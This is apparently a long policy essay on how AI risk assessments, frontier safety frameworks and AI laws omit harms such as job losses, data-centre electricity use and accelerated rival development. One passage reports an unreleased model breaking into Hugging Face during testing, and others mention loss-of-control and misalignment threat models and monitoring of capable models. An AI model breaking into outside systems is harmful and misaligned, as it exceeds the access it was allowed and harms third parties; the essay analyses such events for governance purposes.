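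The second fault is worst when likely harms tend to be small and unlikely ones large. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because its rankings are worse than random ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix counts a chance above 50% as high and a loss above $500 million as high. A harm with one high rating is "medium" and a harm with none is "low". A 70% chance of losing $50 million is then medium, and so is a 5% chance of losing $700 million. Each has an expected cost of $35 million. A 40% chance of losing $350 million is low, although its expected cost is $140 million. The matrix therefore wrongly ranks this harm below both of the others, whereas a coin toss would get each comparison right half the time.

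The blog Eight to Late (2009), explaining Cox's paper, adds that such mixtures are quite common. AI companies also create one if they put certain but moderate harms on the same grid as unlikely catastrophes.

These faults don't discredit multiplying probability by severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes the same faults and recommends replacing the grids with fully quantitative estimates, including probability distributions. Others would rather repair the grids. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, note that forecasters increasingly use matrices to decide on public warnings, sometimes with perverse results, and propose a more coherent method.

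### Safeguards that only change the odds

After rating the risks, the company has to treat them. To help prevent the attack, it can block suspicious requests, monitor accounts and check who its customers are. If these measures halve the chance of an attack, they reduce expected harm by $50 million. They don't help the complaints staff, who lose their jobs because the model works as intended.

A risk manager can also reduce a harm or advise against going ahead. The company could release the model in stages, so that employers shrink their staff through retirements and resignations. It could also pay for retraining or sell to fewer customers. But these are commercial decisions, and the engineers who run safety tests rarely have the authority to make them.

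The monitoring system that Banerjee and Raju propose has a similar limitation. They divide a system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and give each a budget. When the risk gets too high, their method infers which component is the likely source and reconfigures it. This is sensible for a faulty dataset, but when employers replace people with a model that works properly, there is no faulty component to find. Banerjee and Raju call their three components a first approximation and say that others could add more, such as the setting in which people use the system. The job losses would have to be counted under that added component.

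### Comparison with rivals

Assessors often count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already pose. Koessler and her co-authors think this is usually the better measure when AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime. They also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

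With job losses, the comparison can leave the whole harm uncounted. Suppose that ten companies have equally good models for handling complaints, any one of which could replace all 10,000 people. Each company concludes that if it held back, employers would buy from one of the other nine and the same people would lose their jobs. All ten therefore report a marginal harm of zero, even though the workers lose $500 million.

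Each company has correctly assessed the marginal harm of its own choice. If it can't save any jobs by holding back, that is relevant to its decision. But a regulator who can bind all ten companies faces a different choice, where the marginal harm is the full $500 million. Koessler and her co-authors see the same danger with catastrophic risks. If companies may take their competitors' future models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

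They also ask whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models. If it does, a company can make the harm disappear from the assessment even if it has no rivals. It could release the model as 20 small upgrades, each of which displaces 500 people at a cost of $25 million. Each upgrade does little damage compared with the version before it.

### Acceptance by the firm

The company's board decides whether to accept any harm that remains. Suppose the company and its customers would gain $400 million from the release, while workers would lose $500 million. The release would do $100 million more harm than good, but a board that considers only the company's own objectives will still approve it, because the loss falls on the workers.

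A threshold that the company sets in advance gives some protection against this. Koessler and her co-authors argue that it stops managers from deciding, once they have seen an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. They admit that it also gives managers a reason to produce low estimates. When a harm is certain, managers can't lower the probability estimate, but they can still argue that displaced workers will find new jobs quickly. Partly for such reasons, the paper describes regulators as the most legitimate people to set thresholds. It also lists the consent of those affected as a possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, which would be very different from requiring board approval.

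### Kaminski's "policy baggage"

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers who treat AI harms as risks take on "policy baggage", the habits and blind spots that risk regulation has acquired in other fields.

Kaminski's first complaint is that risk regulation tends to be "techno-correctionist," a term she borrows from another legal scholar, Jessica Eaglin. Regulators ask a company to find and reduce the faults in its system so that people can use it, but they seldom ask whether anyone should use it at all. Kaminski writes in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that choosing risk regulation already involves a choice to develop and use AI.

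Her second complaint is that the approach works best on problems people can quantify. Limiting the amount of a toxic chemical in a river is easier than telling a developer to make a system fair. Numbers can also conceal political choices. American regulators had only animal studies to help them decide how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, so they used a factor of one hundred to convert the results. That factor came more from intuition than from evidence, though it looked scientific. Kaminski adds that risk regulation usually has no means of compensating people when it fails. She also warns that a single set of rules for every kind of AI can overregulate some systems and underregulate others. Sharp tiers like those in the draft EU AI Act avoid that problem but can create "cliff effects", where a small difference between two systems leads to very different duties.

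The first complaint fits the job losses closely. The model has no fault to repair, so regulators who only look for faults will have nothing to do. But only some regulators work this way, and risk regulation doesn't require it. Kaminski herself points to American regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors, who forbid a product until they consider it safe enough.

The second complaint fits lost wages and electricity use less well, because they are among the easiest effects of AI to measure. Assessors leave them out for other reasons, such as a rule that only events count. Kaminski has mostly bias, privacy and dignity in mind. Her point does apply to what people lose besides wages when they lose a job, such as a skill that took twenty years to learn.

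Kaminski wants to keep risk regulation, and she counts as a risk any harm that will happen "in all likelihood—or even certitude" but has not happened yet. She thinks much of the conflict over AI rules comes from people using the same word for different things. Some want precise calculations, some want public disclosure and debate, some want regulators to focus on the most dangerous systems, and some want companies to manage their own risks internally. AI laws have mostly followed the last two approaches, so the public will never see many of the assessments. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf without outside scrutiny.

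### Replies from the defenders of risk

The simplest defence is that expected harm already gives the right answer, because it ranks the job losses first. The budgets that Banerjee and Raju propose would also work. If a regulator allowed a product $300 million of expected harm, the attack would use up a third of that, and the job losses alone would stop the release.

Defenders can add that the ranking is uncertain, because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to within a factor of ten. If it is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two expected harms are equal, and if it is 1 in 100, the attack's is twice as large. Koessler and her co-authors call unreliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds for AI, since there are few past incidents to learn from. A safety team may therefore be right to concentrate on catastrophes, but it would still need another reason to leave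 out the job losses altogether.

Risk thresholds can also take account of benefits. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and her co-authors say that regulators can allow a higher limit for an activity with greater benefits. A harm that is certain exceeds any limit on probability alone, so the limit has to apply to the harm's size. A regulator might, for example, allow an AI release to displace up to a set number of people in a year.

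Weighing harms against benefits is difficult. Maritime regulators used aviation to decide how much benefit to society should justify one expected death, and they estimated aviation's benefits from airlines' revenue. Koessler and her co-authors object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. When AI causes job losses, revenue can also overstate the benefits. An employer that pays $100 million for a model that handles complaints may be using money it saves on wages. An assessor who counts that revenue as a benefit but leaves out the lost wages as a second-order effect has counted only one side of a transfer.

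### Rules about management

Coglianese and Crum (2025) offer a more practical defence in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to write a detailed rule for each danger. They prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires each firm to identify the harms its products might do, write a plan to deal with them, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors then inspect the plans. Coglianese and Crum compare this to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but needs a person to hold the other end.

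This approach can apply to more than accidents. A legislature could require AI companies to plan for displaced workers, just as it requires food companies to plan for contamination. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in American states that require factories to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after similar rules for food safety. Because much factory pollution comes from normal operation, the pollution result suggests that planning requirements can reduce harms that occur without an accident.

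Pollution may be an easier case than job losses, though. A factory can often make the same product with less waste, and may save money on materials, but a company that sells a replacement for complaints staff can't displace fewer of them without selling less. Coglianese and Crum say regulators should ask whether a firm's goals match their own, and here the goals plainly conflict. They also warn that firms may "go through the motions" and write plans that nobody follows, which is more likely when a serious plan would reduce the firm's sales.

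Coglianese and Crum's advice on when to require a leash might also leave these harms out. They suggest asking whether a person doing the same task would need regulating, and what the worst result of using the AI could be. A person who answers complaints needs no risk regulation, and the worst the model could do to a customer is probably to be rude or give bad advice. Neither question covers the 10,000 people who used to do the work. Coglianese and Crum also recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would include those people only if the regulator counts lost jobs as a cost.

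### Formula or institutions?

Most of these faults come from choices institutions make. An assessor can multiply probability by severity without looking only for events, ignoring losses under $100 billion or using a grid with five rows. The matrix is the hardest to justify, because an assessor who knows the two numbers well enough to rate them can usually multiply them. Scopes and gates are easier to justify because they let specialists concentrate on catastrophes. They do damage only when nobody else is responsible for what the specialists leave out.

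Better arithmetic inside a company will not solve the problems of rivals and acceptance. The ten companies can all calculate perfectly and still each report a marginal harm of zero. Someone with authority over all ten has to assess their combined effect, and the workers need a representative other than the board.

The formula cannot distinguish a certain loss from a gamble with the same average, and it also does not account for how a loss is divided among people. A release that costs 10,000 workers $50,000 each gets the same score as one that costs 100 million customers $5 each, because both losses total $500 million. An assessor can correct for this by giving more weight to large individual losses, but the formula does not supply the weights, so the assessor has to base them on a view about fairness.

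## Which harms do frontier safety frameworks and AI laws cover?

Specialists in catastrophes can safely ignore job losses if somebody else is dealing with them. The large AI companies have chosen to focus on catastrophes in their *frontier safety frameworks*, which are published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to safeguards. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have chosen a similar focus. The frameworks leave out job losses and the use of electricity, water and land, and they cover only one form of faster AI development. The laws cover slightly more, mainly in Europe.

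### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI tests its most advanced models for three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

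OpenAI tracks a capability this closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

- **Plausible.** Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests of what a model can do closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, on the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
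- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Applied to the three harms, the criteria give mixed results.

| Criterion | Job losses | Electricity, water and land | Faster AI development by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, but not because of a capability | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Not by testing a model | No |
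| Severe | If losses add up across products | If use adds up across many sites | Through later accidents or attacks |
| Net new | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not | Partly | Yes, since nobody can give back lost time |

Job losses meet OpenAI's criteria better than one might expect. Testers can check whether a model can do a bookkeeper's work, though the number of bookkeepers who lose their jobs also depends on prices and on what employers decide. Severity isn't much of an obstacle either, because OpenAI considers a whole area of capability and so counts losses from many products together. If each lost job costs a worker $50,000, as in the example of the complaints staff, the damage reaches $200 billion at four million jobs. The recorded losses are much smaller so far. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026), a critique of AI governance, reports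 that employers blamed AI for 54,836 American layoffs in 2025, which would come to about $2.7 billion at the same $50,000 each. But the criterion requires only a plausible scenario, and four million jobs is roughly one in forty American jobs.

The main obstacle is the last criterion. Employers dismiss people over months and years, and governments know how to pay benefits and run retraining courses. Kandasamy argues that these measures are not enough, because skills fade once people leave an occupation and displaced workers in middle-skill jobs still earn less ten years later. Even so, OpenAI's criterion depends on whether a remedy is feasible, so it can exclude a translator's job loss even if her government never helps her.

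Electricity use does not meet OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, even though it is the easiest of the three harms to measure, because the criterion refers to tests of a model's capabilities. Those tests don't show how much power a model uses, and two models with the same capabilities can use very different amounts. The damage also has to be very large to count as severe. If the pollution and higher prices caused by a data centre cost other people $100 for every megawatt-hour it uses, the 100-megawatt data centre described earlier would do about $88 million of damage a year. About 2,300 data centres of that size would together do $200 billion of damage a year.

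Faster development by rivals fails the same criterion. A laboratory can test a model's knowledge of chemistry, but it has no test that would show how many weeks sooner a competitor will release its next model.

OpenAI does track another kind of acceleration, the speed that its models add to its own research. Its category for AI self-improvement reaches High when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. One sign of the Critical threshold is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, for several months. OpenAI's stated reason for the category is the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" that could do severe and potentially irremediable harm. A release that made ten rivals hurry could have much the same effect,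 but OpenAI has no category for the speed that its releases add to other companies' research. A practical reason for the difference is that a company can test its own models but can't inspect its competitors' plans.

### A framework under revision

The criteria may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI also suspected that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that it had, still using the existing framework.

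OpenAI's response suggests how much a company may do when its framework covers a harm. Constantin writes that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing these models need. If OpenAI learned that a model would displace 10,000 people, nothing in the five criteria would lead it to pause training.

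The monitoring is also an example of how reducing a covered risk can increase a harm that the framework leaves out. If electricity use rises in step with computing, a training run that would have used 50 gigawatt-hours uses 60. Most people would probably accept the extra 10 gigawatt-hours to prevent another break-in. But unless someone records the extra electricity as a harm, nobody can check whether a form of monitoring that uses less electricity would have worked as well.

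### How Anthropic chooses its threats

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is vaguer about severity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, deals with catastrophic risks. These are the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic attaches no number of deaths or dollars to the phrase. The policy sets thresholds for four threats:

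- models that help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- models that help well-funded teams develop new ones;
- models with wide access to important systems that could sabotage them;
- models that automate research in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security, including AI itself.

Mass unemployment could in principle destabilise global systems, but it isn't on Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes that it also considers other risks important, and it addresses them through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

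One of the thresholds does involve replacing workers. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change. The first test measures labour displacement very directly, though only in one company. Anthropic uses the result to judge whether AI is about to advance dangerously fast and doesn't consider the loss of the scientists' jobs.

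Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains how the company chose these threats. Anthropic gives priority to threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and that AI clearly worsens more than other technologies and background conditions do. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare or have done little damage, unless AI is likely to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would come with little warning, which would make prevention more important.

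Anthropic refers to "expected" damages in a footnote to the first criterion and defines them by the same formula as Banerjee and Raju. By that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of an engineered pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage equals the certain loss of 200,000 jobs valued at $50,000 each. Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates these damages and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would score highly.

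Job losses meet the other criteria less well than a pandemic does. Earlier waves of automation also put people out of work, but most of the affected economies created new jobs, so an assessor might expect the same again. Lost jobs also show up in monthly statistics, which gives a government time to respond, whereas a pandemic may be out of control before anyone identifies the pathogen. These are sensible reasons to put the pandemic first even when the expected damages are equal, but they assume that a government will act on the warning.

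Faster development by rivals fits Anthropic's criteria better than either of the other harms does, because the possible damage is large, AI is obviously the cause, and there may be little warning. Anthropic discusses the subject in its February report as a complication that affects all its other estimates.

Two features of Anthropic's method would also be useful for ordinary harms. The first addresses the problem of the ten companies that each report no marginal harm. For each threat, Anthropic estimates both the risk its models add to everyone else's and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Companies that sold software for answering complaints could do the same. Each would report zero marginal harm and $500 million in harm from the whole industry, so a regulator could see from the second figure that there was harm to regulate.

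The other feature is an explicit comparison of risks with benefits. Anthropic promises to explain whether the risks it has identified are justified by benefits to the world, and in February it concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Some of the benefits it describes are everyday ones. More than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days, and its researchers had published data on how AI could affect the job market. The only costs it assesses are the four catastrophic threats, so it counts its research on jobs as a benefit without counting lost jobs as a cost.

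Anthropic might still pass a fuller test, since the benefits of AI may be far larger than the lost wages and the power bills combined. But an argument that catastrophic risks are low and that the company does useful things can't establish that society gains overall, because it leaves out the costs that are most likely to occur. Anthropic also wrote that it thought current risks were low, and that it would have to rely more on its account of the benefits if those risks rose.

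According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out three threat models, covering misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The list is shorter than the one in February's report mainly because it combines the two kinds of weapons threat.

Kandasamy finds that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, define levels of risk by testing for dangerous capabilities, and that only internal review boards enforce them. These tests can't measure electricity use, as OpenAI's criteria show, and they can give only a rough idea of how many people will lose work.

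### ASTRA and the "new version" test

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia et al., 2026), an Indian framework unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name, gives an unusually clear reason for leaving labour out. It defines an AI safety risk as a hazard that comes from a flaw in a system's design and makes the system depart from its intended function. Its rule of thumb for practitioners is that a risk belongs in the framework if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A lending model that rejects people because of their caste qualifies, since engineers can retrain it on better data.

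They put labour disruption in a separate category, along with digital addiction and the decline of people's thinking skills. They write that these risks are "ill-defined, systemic, and cannot be solved through technical iteration alone". They omit these harms even though they describe them as including some of the most existential threats from AI.

The point about technical iteration is sound, because an engineer who improves a model for answering complaints will usually make it better at replacing complaints staff. The company could design a tool that helps the staff instead, but employers who want to cut wages would buy from a competitor. Calling the harm ill-defined is less convincing. A lost job is at least as easy to define as an unfair lending decision, and Aggarwal and colleagues accept that assessors often can't estimate the probability of the risks they do include.

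Their rule of thumb and their definition also give different results for electricity use. It meets the rule of thumb, because a new version that needed half as much computing for each answer would use less power. It doesn't meet the definition, because a model that uses a lot of power is still doing what its designers intended. The rule of thumb seems more useful here, because a safety team that asked whether a new version could reduce each harm would find some electricity savings that a search for flaws would miss. However, cheaper answers might attract more users and push total electricity use back up.

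### Hiring tools and systemic risk in Europe

The EU AI Act sorts systems into four tiers by use. Software that chooses whom to hire is in the high-risk tier, but software does not enter that tier just because it replaces workers. Suppose a bank uses one system to pick 20 new clerks from 500 applicants, and another to answer the letters that 2,000 clerks used to answer. The bank and its supplier have strict duties for the first system. For the second, they may only have to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. Kandasamy makes the general point that a firm can comply with every rule in the Act while eliminating thousands of jobs.

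European lawmakers put hiring software in the high-risk tier because it can discriminate, and discrimination violates an applicant's rights. But a clerk whose job disappears usually has no right to keep it. Other laws cover redundancies, whether the employer replaces people with AI, older software or workers abroad.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models could reach further. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "actual" as well as reasonably foreseeable negative effects on areas including public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The preamble adds economic security. Because effects that are already happening count, this definition suits harms that are certain better than most definitions of risk do.

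The effect must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread widely. Job losses could meet both conditions. If a new model could do a task that no earlier one could, and a million Europeans lost their jobs within a year, a lawyer could argue that the losses were an actual effect on society that came from the model's capabilities. Faster development by rivals would fit similarly, because the new capability makes competitors hurry. Electricity use is harder to fit because it depends on how much computing a company does, and it would be just as high if the training run produced a useless model.

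In practice, companies assess a narrower set of risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they are complying with the Act, names four systemic risks that every signatory has to examine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in Europe and California, lists them as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, and its examples include risks to the environment and to economic security. A developer could therefore add job losses under the Code's existing wording, but OpenAI lists only the four required risks.

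Manipulation shows that it makes a difference whether lawmakers name a risk. In 2025 OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would address it in other ways, such as through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. By May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced the new governance framework, harmful manipulation had returned to the company's published list of risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. If lawmakers also named job losses as a risk, companies would probably start without a settled method for them too.

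EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to include a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see. The law doesn't limit that consumption, and developers don't have to publish the figure or report water or land use. Still, a regulator that wanted to charge for electricity or cap its use would need the figure first.

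### The single-incident rule in California and New York

American state laws set a lower threshold for severity than OpenAI does. The legal definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". This follows California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks. The law covers an incident only if the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

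New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, but only if they came about through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

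California's $1 billion threshold is a two-hundredth of the $200 billion at which job losses might count as severe under OpenAI's framework, but the lower threshold makes no difference to whether any of the three harms is covered. Together, the 400 products that each cost workers $500 million do 200 times as much damage as the threshold requires. But that damage comes from thousands of employers making separate decisions over several years, and no court would call that a single incident. Lost wages are also not obviously damage to property, and a model that answers complaints is not committing a crime. A data centre's electricity use falls outside the law for the same reasons.

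Faster development by rivals isn't covered either, although it may make an incident more likely. Suppose a laboratory's release leads a competitor to skip two months of testing, and the competitor's model then helps someone poison a city's water. The competitor would have to report the incident because its model caused it, but the first laboratory would have nothing to report.

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose incidents. An incident has a date and usually a cause, so a law can require a company to report it within a set number of days, and a court can decide whether the company did. A duty to report every job that a model replaced would be much harder to follow. In the example of the fifty thousand firms, the developer doesn't know who the clerks are, and often the employer could not say whether a clerk left because of the software or because business was slow. These difficulties are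 reasons for a different kind of duty, such as a yearly estimate of total job losses in the occupations a product is sold for, but they don't show that the losses are too uncertain to regulate.

### Should catastrophe policies stay narrow?

In their defence, the companies argue that a safety framework should do one job well. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks will produce sturdier safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. OpenAI writes that it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. Few people can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Those who can are unlikely to know much about pensions or power lines, and they couldn't change either one.

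The way the frameworks operate is another argument for leaving job losses out of them. OpenAI's basic rule is to stop until a risk is low enough. That suits a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because engineers can add safeguards and then release it. But a model that does bookkeeping well will replace some bookkeepers, whatever safeguards it has. If the same rule applied to those jobs, OpenAI would have to keep the product off the market or waive the rule every time. Staff who regularly waived it for job losses might become less strict about epidemics. Job losses would be better handled under a separate rule that lets a company proceed on conditions, such as giving notice or paying towards retraining.

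So the defence is reasonable, but it depends on others having both the duty and the power to deal with what the frameworks leave out. How much of each they have varies considerably across the three harms.

**Electricity, water and land** already have the most policy covering them. Governments had planning authorities, electricity price regulators and permits for taking water from rivers long before language models existed. A company can't connect a 100-megawatt building to the grid without approval, which can come with conditions. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a project in southern Ohio of about eight gigawatts, eighty times the size of the data centre in the earlier example. The project will pay its own energy and infrastructure costs and use closed-loop cooling, and OpenAI is adding a $40 million community fund. OpenAI made these promises outside its Preparedness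 Framework, and they don't need to be part of it. Local authorities may not be strong enough to get good terms from such large companies, but a paragraph about electricity in a safety framework would not solve that problem.

**Job losses** fall under more general policies. Most rich countries pay unemployment benefits, and American employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. How much help people get depends heavily on where they live. Kandasamy puts Danish and Swedish spending on programmes that help people back into work at roughly ten times the American level.

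These policies take effect when an employer dismisses somebody. They don't require anyone to estimate job losses when a developer decides to release a model, which is when it would be easiest to slow the rollout or set money aside. Kandasamy surveyed 32 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none with an enforceable limit on total job losses or any other measurable threshold for economic stability. Kandasamy calls this an architectural failure. Each instrument covers a single system or product, whereas job losses accumulate across many products that each comply with the rules.

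That diagnosis is right about the instruments, but the test is demanding. Few laws on any technology set an enforceable limit on total job losses. Legislators have never capped the number of cashiers that self-service tills may replace, for example, and most economists would advise against it. A country with generous benefits and good retraining might handle displacement well even if its AI law doesn't mention it. The survey's finding is more worrying for countries where benefits and retraining are weak, because displaced workers there have little else to rely on.

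Through its Economic Index research, Anthropic tracks how AI is spreading through the labour market and gathers data on its possible effects on jobs. A labour ministry could use this data to decide where to offer retraining. But none of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends on this data, so even a very bad forecast for jobs would not by itself delay a release.

**Faster AI development by rivals** falls under almost no other policy. No planning authority or benefits office deals with it, and a labour ministry has no reason to. A single company can do little about it, as Anthropic explains in its account of its own policy. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, because if one developer paused while others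 carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It doesn't commit itself to the industry recommendations, which are stricter, apart from some promises that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to oversee every frontier developer and decide whether each has made an adequate case for safety. The overseers could consider how one company's release affects the others, which no company can do alone. European and Californian laws require developers to assess and document the risks of their own models, but leave the industry's overall pace to the companies' separate decisions.

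## How do developers account for speeding up AI development?

A *capability externality* is a side effect that advances general AI capabilities. The idea first concerned safety research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned that work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and so lead to dangerous systems sooner.

To be truthful, a model has to know the facts, judge how sure it is of them and report what it believes. A team can raise a model's truthfulness score by improving any of these, and the easiest way may be to teach it more facts, which also makes it better at almost everything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to prefer goals such as honesty, which add little to general capability, and to judge a project by whether it improves safety relative to capability.

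### Safety tests that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured the overlap between safety and capability tests by checking whether the language models that did well on a safety test were simply the more capable ones. For dozens of models, the paper combined results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score. This score was the weighted sum that captured the most variation among the models, about three quarters of it.

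More capable models often scored higher on safety tests. On ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation with capability was about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At that level, nearly two thirds of the variation in rank on these tests was associated with capability. Some tests of social bias had weak or negative correlations with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

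A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". Their results don't show that any particular safety technique speeds up AI, because a correlation across models can't separate the effect of one technique from the other differences between the models. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the correlations.

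### How a new model helps competitors

Ordinary products can also speed up AI development as a side effect. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described three ways its models may help other developers build powerful AI sooner.

- Competitors can *distil* a model, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic forbids this and tries to prevent it.
- Competitors can learn from leaks, or study a model and work out how its developer improved it.
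- A model that sells well draws investors to the whole industry, and a company that reserves a lot of computing power encourages suppliers to provide more.

All of this can happen even if Anthropic's own safeguards are perfect. A competitor that distils a model may copy its knowledge of chemistry without copying its refusal to help with weapons.

In February Anthropic wrote only that it "may be" accelerating others. Nine months later its chief executive was more direct. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If he is right, Anthropic knows that it speeds up its rivals' development and accepts this for the sake of larger benefits. Anthropic calls the effects "inherently difficult to quantify" and does not estimate how many weeks or months a release takes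 off anyone's schedule.

### A cost-benefit test with a gap in it

In its February report, Anthropic mentioned acceleration only as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its low risk ratings before declaring its cost-benefit test passed. A caveat can be left out of such a test only if it is too small to change the result. If Anthropic's benefits exceeded its direct risks by $20 billion, and the effect of acceleration lay anywhere between a gain of $30 billion and a loss of $50 billion, the total could be anything from a gain of $50 billion to a loss of $30 billion, so Anthropic could not tell whether it had passed.

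The report also treats effects on competitors unevenly. Anthropic claims that one of its main benefits is developing safety practices cheap enough for other companies to adopt. Both this benefit and the harm from acceleration depend on how competitors behave, and both are hard to measure. Yet Anthropic counts the benefit in favour of continuing and gives the harm no weight in its final assessment.

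The August 2026 report discusses acceleration again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, the blogger Mowshowitz lists several routes to acceleration: distillation, the spread of Anthropic's internal research, the investment that its success attracts, and developers who use Claude to build their own AI, against Anthropic's terms. He adds one of his own, that companies push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

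Anthropic's risk ratings changed more than its account of speeding up AI development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its rating for automated research rose by the same amount, and Mowshowitz notes that the company was less confident in that rating than before. The list of benefits grew to include the delayed release of a powerful model, Mythos Preview, and support for several safety laws, but the verdict stayed the same. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether they justify its existence.

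### Why the automated-research threshold misses rivals

Most of the help that a release gives to competitors would fall below Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which a doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, two years of such progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

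A doubling in the rate of progress doesn't count toward the threshold if it comes from more staff or more computing power. If a successful release by Anthropic persuaded investors to back a competitor, which then hired twice as many researchers, bought several times as many chips and doubled its rate of progress, Anthropic would have helped cause the acceleration. The threshold would still not be met, because the doubling came from the added researchers and chips.

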